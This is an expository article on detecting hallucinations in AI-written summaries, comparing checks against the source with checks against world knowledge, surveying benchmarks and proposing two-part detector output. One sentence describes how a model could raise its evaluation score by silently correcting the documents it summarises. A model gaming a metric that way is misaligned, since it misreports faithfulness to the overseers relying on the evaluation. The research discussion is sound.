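Most of the useful information came from the posterior. Removing it lowered the F1 score for truth from 81.8 to 70.3, while removing the prior lowered it only to 80.1. The model that computed the posterior was a version of BART trained on XSum, like the summariser being checked. Many true additions had a high posterior under this model but a very low one under a version trained on CNN and Daily Mail stories. EntFA therefore seems to have relied heavily on knowledge from the same BBC articles used to train the summariser.

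On FHSumBench, the benchmark with inserted descriptions, Qi and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.3205 for EntFA, against 0.3185 for random labels. EntFA recognised 24% of the true additions, 60% of the false ones and 10% of the summaries with no addition. This suggests that EntFA had learned what true and false additions look like in BART's BBC summaries rather than how to judge truth in general.

Other differences probably contributed. FHSumBench includes CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose summaries are longer. It adds descriptions to summaries, and a description such as "football club" may contain no named entity for EntFA to score. FHSumBench also requires one label per summary, so a mistake about a single entity can make the whole label wrong. EntFA was already weak at scoring whole summaries on XSum, where its scores correlated with human judgements of truth at only 0.18 and 0.27 in two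 datasets. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

### Language models as judges

A large language model stores far more factual knowledge than BART, but that knowledge interferes with checking whether a claim appears in the source. In a sample of GPT-4o's errors on FHSumBench, the most common mistake was treating a true claim that was missing from the article as if the article contained it. Retrieval corrected only about half of these errors.

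In its written reasoning about the Scottish health study, GPT-4o described the phrase "home nation of the United Kingdom" as factual but irrelevant to the article's main points, and then declared the summary faithful. It was right about Scotland, but it used its own knowledge to answer a question about the article. A developer can make this error less likely by running the source check separately and requiring a quotation from the source for every "supported" verdict.

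A model's memory is better suited to the world check, because models recognise facts more reliably than they recall them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT 5.4 about the scores of basketball games. For games from around 2013, it produced the right score 50% of the time. When given a score to check, it accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

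If half of the claims are true, those rates mean that 87% of the claims GPT 5.4 accepts are true, as are 19% of the claims it rejects. The model's judgments are useful for sorting claims, but more than one in eight accepted claims would still be false.

Facts that change are harder to check from a model's own knowledge. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and then on new versions with different answers. The models gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to check a proposed cure. The training text never stated that the old answer was wrong, and real updates rarely do either.

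GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder form of this weakness with the weekly American music charts. They were less likely to reject the wrong song for a given rank if it had held that rank in a neighbouring week. When checking who holds an office, a judge might similarly accept the person's predecessor or successor, because many texts link both names to the post.

It is unclear how much extra reasoning helps. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study by Google Research and Technion described in Dickson's *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning* (2026), found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. Reasoning recovered up to 65% of the facts that models could not recall directly. Davidson and colleagues, however, found that more reasoning did not meaningfully improve recall or overall checking accuracy,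 and that OpenAI's models became more willing to accept both true and false statements. The two studies tested different facts, and a basketball score is probably harder to recall through related knowledge than, say, a politician's office.

### Why a judge may repeat the writer's mistakes

Language models learn from overlapping collections of text. If a mistake is common online, the model that writes a claim and the model that judges it may both have learned it. If the correct fact is rare, both may lack it, and the judge may accept the writer's plausible guess. The overlap is greatest when the same model does both jobs.

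Davidson and colleagues found signs of this even between companies. On stock-market closing values, GPT and Gemini models were each over 90% accurate, but their remaining errors coincided at more than twice the rate expected by chance. Let *G* be the event that the writer is wrong about a fact and *J* the event that the judge is wrong about it. If errors coincide at *r* times the chance rate, then

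P(*J* | *G*) = *r* × P(*J*).

If *r* = 2, a judge that is wrong about 8% of facts overall would be wrong about 16% of the facts that the writer got wrong. Those are the facts that produce false claims, so the overall error rate can understate by half how often the judge misses such claims.

Gaps in knowledge are also predictable. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked nearly 9,000 of them. They fitted this formula to the results from 16 of the models:

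quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ).

Here *P* is the number of parameters in the model, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The other three symbols are constants estimated from the data. Size and topic coverage together explained 60% of the variation in quality.

In the steep part of the curve, ten times as many works on a topic raised quality by about 0.08, and ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 in the Llama family. A larger judge model will therefore have some knowledge that a smaller writer model lacks, but the same topics are likely to be obscure for both. Producing a full reference is harder than judging a claim, so the formula is a better guide to where memory weakens than to how often a judge will fail.

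### HDM-2

Some designs use memory for only part of the job. *HalluciNot* (2025), by Paudel, Lyzhov and colleagues at the company AIMon Labs, describes HDM-2, a program built on a language model with 3 billion parameters. It checks a response in two stages:

1. **Context.** A classifier compares the response with the documents the writer received and scores each word. If a sentence's combined score exceeds a chosen threshold, it goes on to the next stage.
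2. **Common knowledge.** Another classifier reads the language model's internal activity as it processes the sentence, and estimates whether the sentence conflicts with generally known facts.

Paudel and colleagues froze the underlying model for the second stage so that training the classifier would not change the model's knowledge. They took the readings from an intermediate layer because the final layers specialise in predicting the next word.

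This order resembles checking a sentence against the source and then against world knowledge, except that the second stage uses the model's memory instead of retrieval. But the first stage does not separate neutral sentences from contradicted ones, and the second has no passage to show the user. The table gives balanced accuracy for the second stage.

| Test | GPT-4o | HDM-2 |
|---|---|---|
| True-False (short, simple statements) | 92.1% | 87.3% |
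| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.9% | 80.4% |
| HDMBench (sentences from model answers) | 67.1% | 71.7% |

The comparison gives HDM-2 an advantage. Its classifier was trained on other examples from the same three datasets, while GPT-4o received only an instruction. That instruction also told GPT-4o to answer "Incorrect" if a sentence was obscure or disputed, so following it could lower GPT-4o's score. For HDMBench, another language model, DeepSeek R1, wrote the labels and people checked only a subset, so a high score there partly reflects agreement with DeepSeek R1's own knowledge.

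HDM-2's design relies on the assumption that models trained on similar data represent common facts in similar ways, so that one model can judge another's output. If that is right, the models probably also share some errors. For company-specific facts, Paudel and colleagues suggest further training on internal documents. The experiments with changing facts are a reason for caution, since a model retrained on a new price list might still accept the old prices.

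### Searching only when the model is unsure

Another way to save effort is to search only for claims the model is not confident about, as FaStFact does. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) follows a similar principle for answering questions, where the model is meant to use its own knowledge broadly and search for rare or recent facts. In the paper's test, a smaller model with search clearly outperformed a larger one without it on short factual questions.

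The earlier rule for human review also applies here, with the cost of a search in place of the cost of a review. Suppose that a search costs 1 cent and always shows whether a claim is true, that discarding a true claim costs 50 cents, and that keeping a false one costs $1. Searching is then worth the cost when the model's probability that the claim is true is between 0.02 and 0.99.

The model may therefore skip the search only when it is almost certain, and its confidence has to be accurate at those extremes. GPT-6 Luna stated a confidence of at least 90% in 47% of its errors, so a 90% threshold would leave those errors unchecked.

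### What models remember in late 2026

The most useful current scores come from a test introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The original version had 6,000 short-answer questions on subjects such as law, health and software, most of them requiring expert knowledge. Models have no search tool and may decline to answer. If *c* answers are correct and *i* incorrect out of *n* questions, the net score is 100 × (*c* − *i*)/*n*.

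| | November 2025 | Late 2026, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 39% (GPT-5 and Grok 4) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Highest net score | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 67 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

Version 1.1, described on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, dropped questions that had become too easy, so the table probably understates the improvement.

Claude Fable 5.2's two scores imply that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly and declined or partially answered another 9%. So when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. The benchmark calls this proportion the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 4%. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third with 8%, presumably by declining most of the questions it couldn't answer.

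How often a model declines to answer affects many such comparisons. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of that benchmark's questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%, before Epoch added an instruction against declining. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Declining is useful in a world check because the program can treat it as "undecided" and then search.

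Search still had a clear advantage over memory in earlier tests. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly from memory, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), the benchmark's paper, reports that models with tools score almost perfectly. The benchmark's questions have short, findable answers, so a search for a typical neutral claim will succeed less often.

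### Which claims still need a search

None of these benchmarks tests late-2026 models on neutral claims, so the division below is a judgement based on evidence about recall, recognition and coverage.

| Claim | Is memory enough? |
|---|---|
| Juncker was President of the Commission in September 2015 | Usually: the fact is old, stable and widely documented |
| A basketball game in 2013 ended with a particular score | For a first sort only |
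| A minister took office last month | No: the training data may predate the appointment |
| A named person sits on a town council | No: few texts mention it |
| A patient needed a ventilator because of septic shock | No: the evidence is in the patient's record |

A model can be unreliable on recent claims even when they concern events from before the end of its training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models on when recurring events had last taken place. Their answers were scattered across different years, often well before the training data ended. The data may contain too few texts about events in its final months for the model to learn them, so a cautious checker should also use a search to verify claims about that period.

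Even for the Juncker claim, relying on the model's own knowledge leaves an editor with no source to cite. That matters little when a developer is estimating error rates across thousands of summaries, provided that people check a sample. When a summary will be published, a quick search supplies a passage to cite and may catch an error shared by the model that wrote the summary and the model judging it.

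## Can a claim be true of the world and still be a hallucination?

A claim can be true of the world and still be a hallucination if "hallucination" means "not supported by the source", but not if it means "false of the world". The summary that gives Mr Juncker's correct office contains a hallucination only in the first sense. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes both uses and adopts the first for its collection of annotated summaries. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) also adopts the first, describing hallucinations as "not necessarily factually incorrect, only ungrounded".

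A world check tests only for hallucination in the second sense. A developer who uses one as a general hallucination detector will pass many claims that the source doesn't support and flag some that report the source accurately.

### The nine combinations

A source check and a world check each have three possible results, so there are nine possible combinations. The table gives an example of each and shows which check would flag it. Here, the source check flags any claim the source doesn't support, and the world check, which uses only public sources, flags any claim they refute.

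| | World check: supported | World check: refuted | World check: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source supports the claim** | Mr Juncker addressed the European Parliament. *Flagged by neither* | Google was founded in 2001. *World check only* | Staff monitored the patient for over 24 hours without antibiotics. *Neither* |
| **Source is neutral** | Mr Juncker is President of the Commission. *Source check only* | Mr Juncker is Vice-President of the Commission. *Both* | The patient is 45 years old. *Source check only* |
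| **Source contradicts the claim** | Water is odourless. *Source check only* | The first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021. *Both* | The patient received antibiotics for 24 hours. *Source check only* |

The water example is from Bao and colleagues, who imagine a passage stating that water has a smell. The patient examples are from *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025), in which language models summarised a discharge report. The report gave no age and recorded monitoring without antibiotics, but the summaries included an age of 45 and 24 hours of antibiotics.

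The two checks disagree in five of the nine cells. If undecided claims count as errors, as they do in FActScore, the checks disagree in only four, but the world check then also flags the accurate sentence about monitoring.

How much the disagreement matters depends on how many claims fall into each cell. About half of Cao and colleagues' neutral entities were true, so a fact-check that flagged all the rest would still miss about half of the entities the articles didn't support.

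Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), who introduced VeriGray in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, assume that the source and the world never contradict each other, which empties the table's cells with Google and water. This simplification is reasonable for reliable news reports, but it doesn't hold for fiction or for articles with errors.

### True details and lucky guesses

Suppose BART summarizes an article and outputs "According to the article, Jean-Claude Juncker is President of the European Commission." The claim about Juncker is true, but attributing it to the article is wrong because the text BART received doesn't contain it. A program that drops "according to the article" when it splits the sentence into claims will find support in Wikipedia and miss the error.

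Readers may take a sentence as a claim about a document's contents even without a phrase like "according to the document", as they would in a summary of a contract. The checker can't settle such a claim with Wikipedia, so it should keep the attribution and compare the claim with the document itself.

A true addition can also be a lucky guess. If a set of hospital notes omits the sex of 100 patients and a model fills it in at random, a world check against the full medical records would flag about 50 of the summaries, while a source check against the notes would flag all 100. The world check counts the false statements correctly but misses about half of the inventions. A developer who wants to know how often the model invents details therefore needs the source check.

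In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) checked 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients against one section of the hospital notes. Many summaries contained details missing from that section. The researchers advise against treating most of these details as errors, because a doctor may know something that nobody recorded or that appears elsewhere in the file.

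A model trained on such summaries learns to add similar details even when it has no source for them. Hegselmann and colleagues removed or replaced the unsupported details in the 100 summaries, then trained Llama 2 on the corrected versions. Its hallucinations, mostly unsupported details, fell from an average of 2.60 to 1.55 per summary. The test covered only 20 patients, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

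### Fiction, mistaken articles and private facts

CH-Wang and colleagues use a passage about Philip K. Dick's character Deckard, who can now afford to buy his wife, Iran, a Nubian goat. They classify three possible summary sentences:

- One has Deckard now able to afford an animal for his wife, which is faithful.
- Another has him buying a goat in Iran, which contradicts the passage, because it mistakes the wife's name for a country.
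- The third describes the Nubian goat as a British breed, which is true but not mentioned in the passage.

A check against the real world could easily reject the first sentence, because the man doesn't exist, and accept the third. It might do better if the search found a plot summary of the novel, but it would then be checking the sentences against the novel instead of the real world.

Errors in the source article cause a similar problem. If a summary repeats its source's wrong year for Google's founding, the reader would benefit from a warning, but it should be about the source. If an evaluation counts the wrong year as the summariser's error, a model can improve its score by silently correcting the documents it is supposed to summarise.

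Public sources are almost useless for checking private facts. A check against them returns "undecided" for the patient's invented age, the false claim about antibiotics and the accurate one about monitoring. Counting every undecided claim as an error would flag nearly every sentence of a good discharge summary, but ignoring them all would miss the invented age and the false claim. VeriFact avoids this problem by checking claims against the patient's own record.

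### True claims in a misleading order

A text can be misleading even when every claim in it passes both checks. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give an example about a couple, Amy and Mike. In the true account, Mike is violent, the relationship ends, and Amy later goes out with John. Another version describes the same events but puts Amy's outing with John first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

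Their benchmark, MontageLie, has 1,303 source texts, which are transcripts of television episodes or passages from books, each with a correct summary. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new text one event at a time, under the instruction that each event happened after the ones before it. The degree of shuffling for *n* events is

(number of pairs in the wrong order) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

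For example, if four events appear in the order 3, 1, 2, 4, two of the six pairs are reversed and the value is 0.33. Zheng and colleagues class values from 0.30 to 0.40 as "hard" and values from 0.05 to 0.15 as "extreme", because a text with fewer reversals is closer to the true order and its errors are harder to detect.

The next table shows how well three methods separated correct summaries from shuffled ones. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

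| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o mini as judge | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, whole text at once | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 |

FActScore did no better than chance, although the same model detected some of the shuffling when given the whole text. Splitting the text into claims discards the order of events before the judge receives the claims. A current model would probably do much better on whole texts, but replacing the judge in FActScore wouldn't restore that order.

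Zheng and colleagues describe these texts as made entirely of truthful statements. The events are reported truthfully, but a text that presents the outing as coming before the violence also makes a false claim about their order. A checker can catch this error if it extracts claims about order. The team's own method, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well as each fact, and beat the other methods that split texts into small units by over 8%. If that means percentage points, DoveScore only reaches about the level of GPT-4o mini reading the whole text.

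The checker has to work out when the text places each event, not just compare the order of sentences, because a truthful summary may use a flashback. MontageLie compares texts with their sources, but a check against the world that splits a text in the same way would miss the same errors.

### HalluLens: consistency with what the model had

Researchers have tried to deal with these cases by defining hallucination more carefully. In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues define it as inconsistency with the input or the training data. They treat factuality, which they judge against established outside sources, separately. For example, a model that stopped training before the 2024 Olympics might name Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Games. That answer would be out of date but consistent with the model's training data, so by this definition it would not be a hallucination.

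The PreciseWikiQA test has 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia pages, which most large models have presumably seen in training. If a hallucination is a wrong or unverifiable answer, GPT-4o hallucinated on 45% of the questions it attempted, compared with 27% for Llama-3.1-405B. But GPT-4o answered 53% of all the questions correctly and Llama only 32%, because Llama declined to answer more than half of them. This is a good reason to report the hallucination rate and the share of correct answers separately.

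Another test, NonExistentRefusal, consists of questions about things that don't exist, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica". Any description of the animal counts as a hallucination, and a model can't guess correctly by luck because there is no true answer. GPT-4o treated the invented things as real 42% of the time and Llama-3.1-405B did so 7% of the time. Both models are long out of date, but the design is still useful for measuring a model's tendency to guess.

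The main difficulty with defining hallucination by consistency with training data is that outsiders can rarely inspect that data. HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a substitute, and its test of long answers splits them into claims and checks them against Wikipedia pages. In practice, this tests whether the claims are true of the world, using a limited knowledge base. If a model repeats a misconception that is common in its training data, the answer is not a hallucination under the definition, but a comparison with Wikipedia would count it as wrong. The test and the definition therefore disagree on the kind of case the definition was meant to handle.

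### A definition with a stated reference world

Liu and colleagues take a different approach in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, which dates from December 2025. They ask evaluators to state three things:

- **The reference world, *W*.** This determines what counts as true, and could be an article, a database or the real world.
- **The view, *V*.** This is the part of *W* that the model can see.
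- **The conflict policy, *P*.** This determines which source wins if two disagree.

These, together with the input *x*, give each claim *c* a status *T*(*x*, *c*) of true, false or unknown. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims has the status false.

In one example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is false if the evaluator checks it against the passage, but true if they check it against the real world. Either verdict is legitimate as long as the evaluator states which reference world they used.

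Whether a neutral claim counts as a hallucination depends on whether the source is treated as complete. In an example about a company's earnings, Liu and colleagues stipulate that the article is a "complete and authoritative description" of events. Suppose a summary correctly adds the city where the company is headquartered. The addition is a hallucination if "complete" means that anything missing from the article is false, but it is unknown and doesn't count if the article may leave things out. Liu and colleagues also advise evaluators not to automatically treat claims they can't evaluate as hallucinations, which fits the second reading better.

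The next table applies both definitions to the difficult cases. "Yes" means that the claim counts as a hallucination.

| Case | HalluLens | Source as reference world | Real world as reference world |
|---|---|---|---|
| True addition to a summary | Yes | Only if the source counts as complete | No |
| Patient's age, guessed correctly in a summary | Yes | Only if the source counts as complete | No |
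| Invented age that nobody can check | Yes | Only if the source counts as complete | No, unknown |
| Faithful summary of a mistaken article | No | No | Yes |
| Common misconception, repeated from memory | No | Not applicable | Yes |
| True events in a false order | Only if the order counts as a claim | Only if the order counts as a claim | Only if the order counts as a claim |

The first three answers for HalluLens follow from its definition of intrinsic hallucination, which covers content that the input doesn't support. The answer for the mistaken article requires some interpretation. Repeating "2001" for Google conflicts with most training data, but Bang and colleagues reserve the extrinsic class for claims that can't be checked against the input, and this one can be.

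Neither definition handles every case well. HalluLens puts a correct, useful explanation in the same class as an invented diagnosis. The unified definition can separate them, but it accepts a lucky guess when the reference is the real world, because a claim's truth doesn't depend on what the model could see. The main benefit of the unified definition is that it requires evaluators to disclose choices they would otherwise leave unstated. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators must still make these choices, including how to split the text and which source to trust.

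### Should a summary contain true additions?

A definition can settle what to call a true addition, but not whether it belongs in a summary. Maynez and colleagues accept true additions that improve a summary. They point out that people naturally draw on background knowledge when they put a text into their own words, and that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. Cao and colleagues agree that such content is "not always undesirable", since Mr Juncker's title helps a reader who doesn't know who he is.

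Ji and colleagues also accept that additions can be informative, but report that most of the literature treats them with caution because they can't be checked against the source, which raises the risk of error. They add that tolerance for additions is very low in summarisation and higher in open-ended conversation, where a reply should also be engaging.

A world check that finds good evidence for an addition resolves part of this concern, because the addition is no longer unverified. But the reader may still believe that the addition came from the source, so the summary should mark it as background or cite the page that supports it.

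FaithBench's labels are meant to represent both sides. Annotators marked passages in summaries by ten language models as "unwanted", "benign" or "questionable". A benign hallucination isn't supported by the source but is supported by world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning, "such that a reader finds ...". A questionable one is open to reasonable disagreement. Each summary then received its worst label.

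Whether benign cases count as errors can change how models compare:

| Model | Unwanted | Unwanted or questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 62.3% | 83.6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 63.9% | 73.8% | 78.7% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than Phi-3 mini on unwanted content but worse when benign content was also counted, because 21% of its summaries contained a benign addition and nothing worse. The rates are high partly because Bao and colleagues chose passages whose summaries automatic detectors had disagreed about. Each model also had only about 60 summaries, so small differences are unreliable.

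Ding and colleagues criticise the benign and questionable labels as vague and hard to apply consistently. One summary claimed that the golfer Camilo Villegas tied a record with two holes-in-one, but the record was for the players' combined total of five that day. Of four FaithBench annotators, one labelled the sentence benign and two labelled it questionable, although it is wrong.

The criticism seems fair, because "benign" combines three questions: whether the source supports the claim, whether the claim is true and whether a reader would welcome it. Even the water example is hard to place, because the claim is true, which suggests "benign", but it also contradicts the passage, which FaithBench treats as one type of unwanted hallucination. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) restated "benign" as supported by world knowledge but absent from the article.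 This definition leaves out the reader's reaction. Bao and colleagues themselves report low agreement on the two intermediate labels and call for a better taxonomy.

Annotators apply VeriGray's "Out-Dependent" label based only on whether the source and outside knowledge together establish the claim. They can check this by finding a web page, and someone else can decide later whether the addition is welcome.

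### A lay summary and a discharge note

That later decision should follow from the task's instructions. A lay summary of medical research is supposed to include explanations, and the SciNews scores showed how a source-only check can penalise people for providing them. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) measured how common these explanations are. Annotators with biomedical training labelled 2,740 sentences from 200 plain-language summaries, mostly of systematic medical reviews. They classed 44% of the sentences as explanations that added to the abstract, and 66% of those had no support in it. About 29% of all the sentences therefore failed a source check, although the reviews' own authors had written them.

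The PlainQAFact program first sorts sentences into simplifications of the abstract and added explanations. It checks simplifications against the abstract alone. For explanations, it also retrieves passages from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. It then generates questions from each sentence, looks for the answers in the evidence and compares them with the sentence. A statement about what a bronchodilator does can therefore pass even if the abstract never mentions bronchodilators.

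The sorting step carries some risk. Human annotators agreed only moderately on which sentences were explanations (Cohen's kappa was 0.43), and 512 of the 1,213 sentences they labeled as explanations concerned methods or results. A textbook can confirm how a drug works, but not what a particular trial found. If the program treats an invented result as an explanation, a passage about a similar trial could seem to support it.

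Instructions for clinical notes are usually stricter, but they also vary. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) counts a fact as supported only if the supplied evidence states or clearly paraphrases every meaningful detail. Medical plausibility and outside knowledge don't count. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), which covers notes written from consultations, accepts a "medically reasonable inference" as supported, even if the doctor never named the diagnosis.

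Suppose a patient's recorded vital signs are all normal and the note describes the patient as "hemodynamically stable". The second rule accepts this, while the first would probably reject it unless the record used equivalent words. The looser rule seems sensible here because a clinician would read the phrase as a summary of the measurements. An inferred diagnosis is riskier, since a later reader may assume a doctor made it and treat the patient accordingly.

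Hegselmann and colleagues make what seems to be the most useful distinction, between claims about the patient and general medical knowledge or advice. Their annotators accepted claims about the patient only if the hospital notes supported them, but allowed general statements such as "Please take your medications as prescribed" without that support. Under this rule, a patient's summary may explain what a bronchodilator does, but may say that the patient uses one only if the notes support it. The same distinction would help with lay summaries, where claims about the trial should come from the paper and definitions can come from elsewhere.

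### What a detector should report

A detector should return the source relation and the world verdict as two separate results for each claim. Let *r*(*c*) be the relation of claim *c* to its source and *w*(*c*) the verdict of the world check. Both senses of "hallucination" then follow:

- **Not supported by the source:** *r*(*c*) is "neutral" or "contradicts".
- **False of the world, as far as the check can tell:** *w*(*c*) is "refuted".

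A "hallucination" label doesn't show which of the two conditions applies. A "no hallucination" label from a world check could apply to a faithful sentence, a true addition or a claim that nobody could verify.

The detector also has to identify what it consulted. Belikova and Rykov treat hallucination as a property of the combination of input, output, available evidence and unit of evaluation, and they attach a date to world knowledge. For the claim about Juncker's office, a useful result would be "neutral towards the BBC article; supported by Wikipedia for September 2015", with the passage attached. For the patient's age, it would be "neutral towards the discharge report; undecided, public sources only", so a hospital would know it still needs to check the patient's file.

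A program that splits the text can easily lose claims about the order of events and about what the source contains, so these claims need their own entries. Whoever sets the task can then apply a rule to the results. A science editor might keep a definition marked "neutral, supported" and add a reference, while a hospital might delete a diagnosis with the same two results because no doctor had recorded it.
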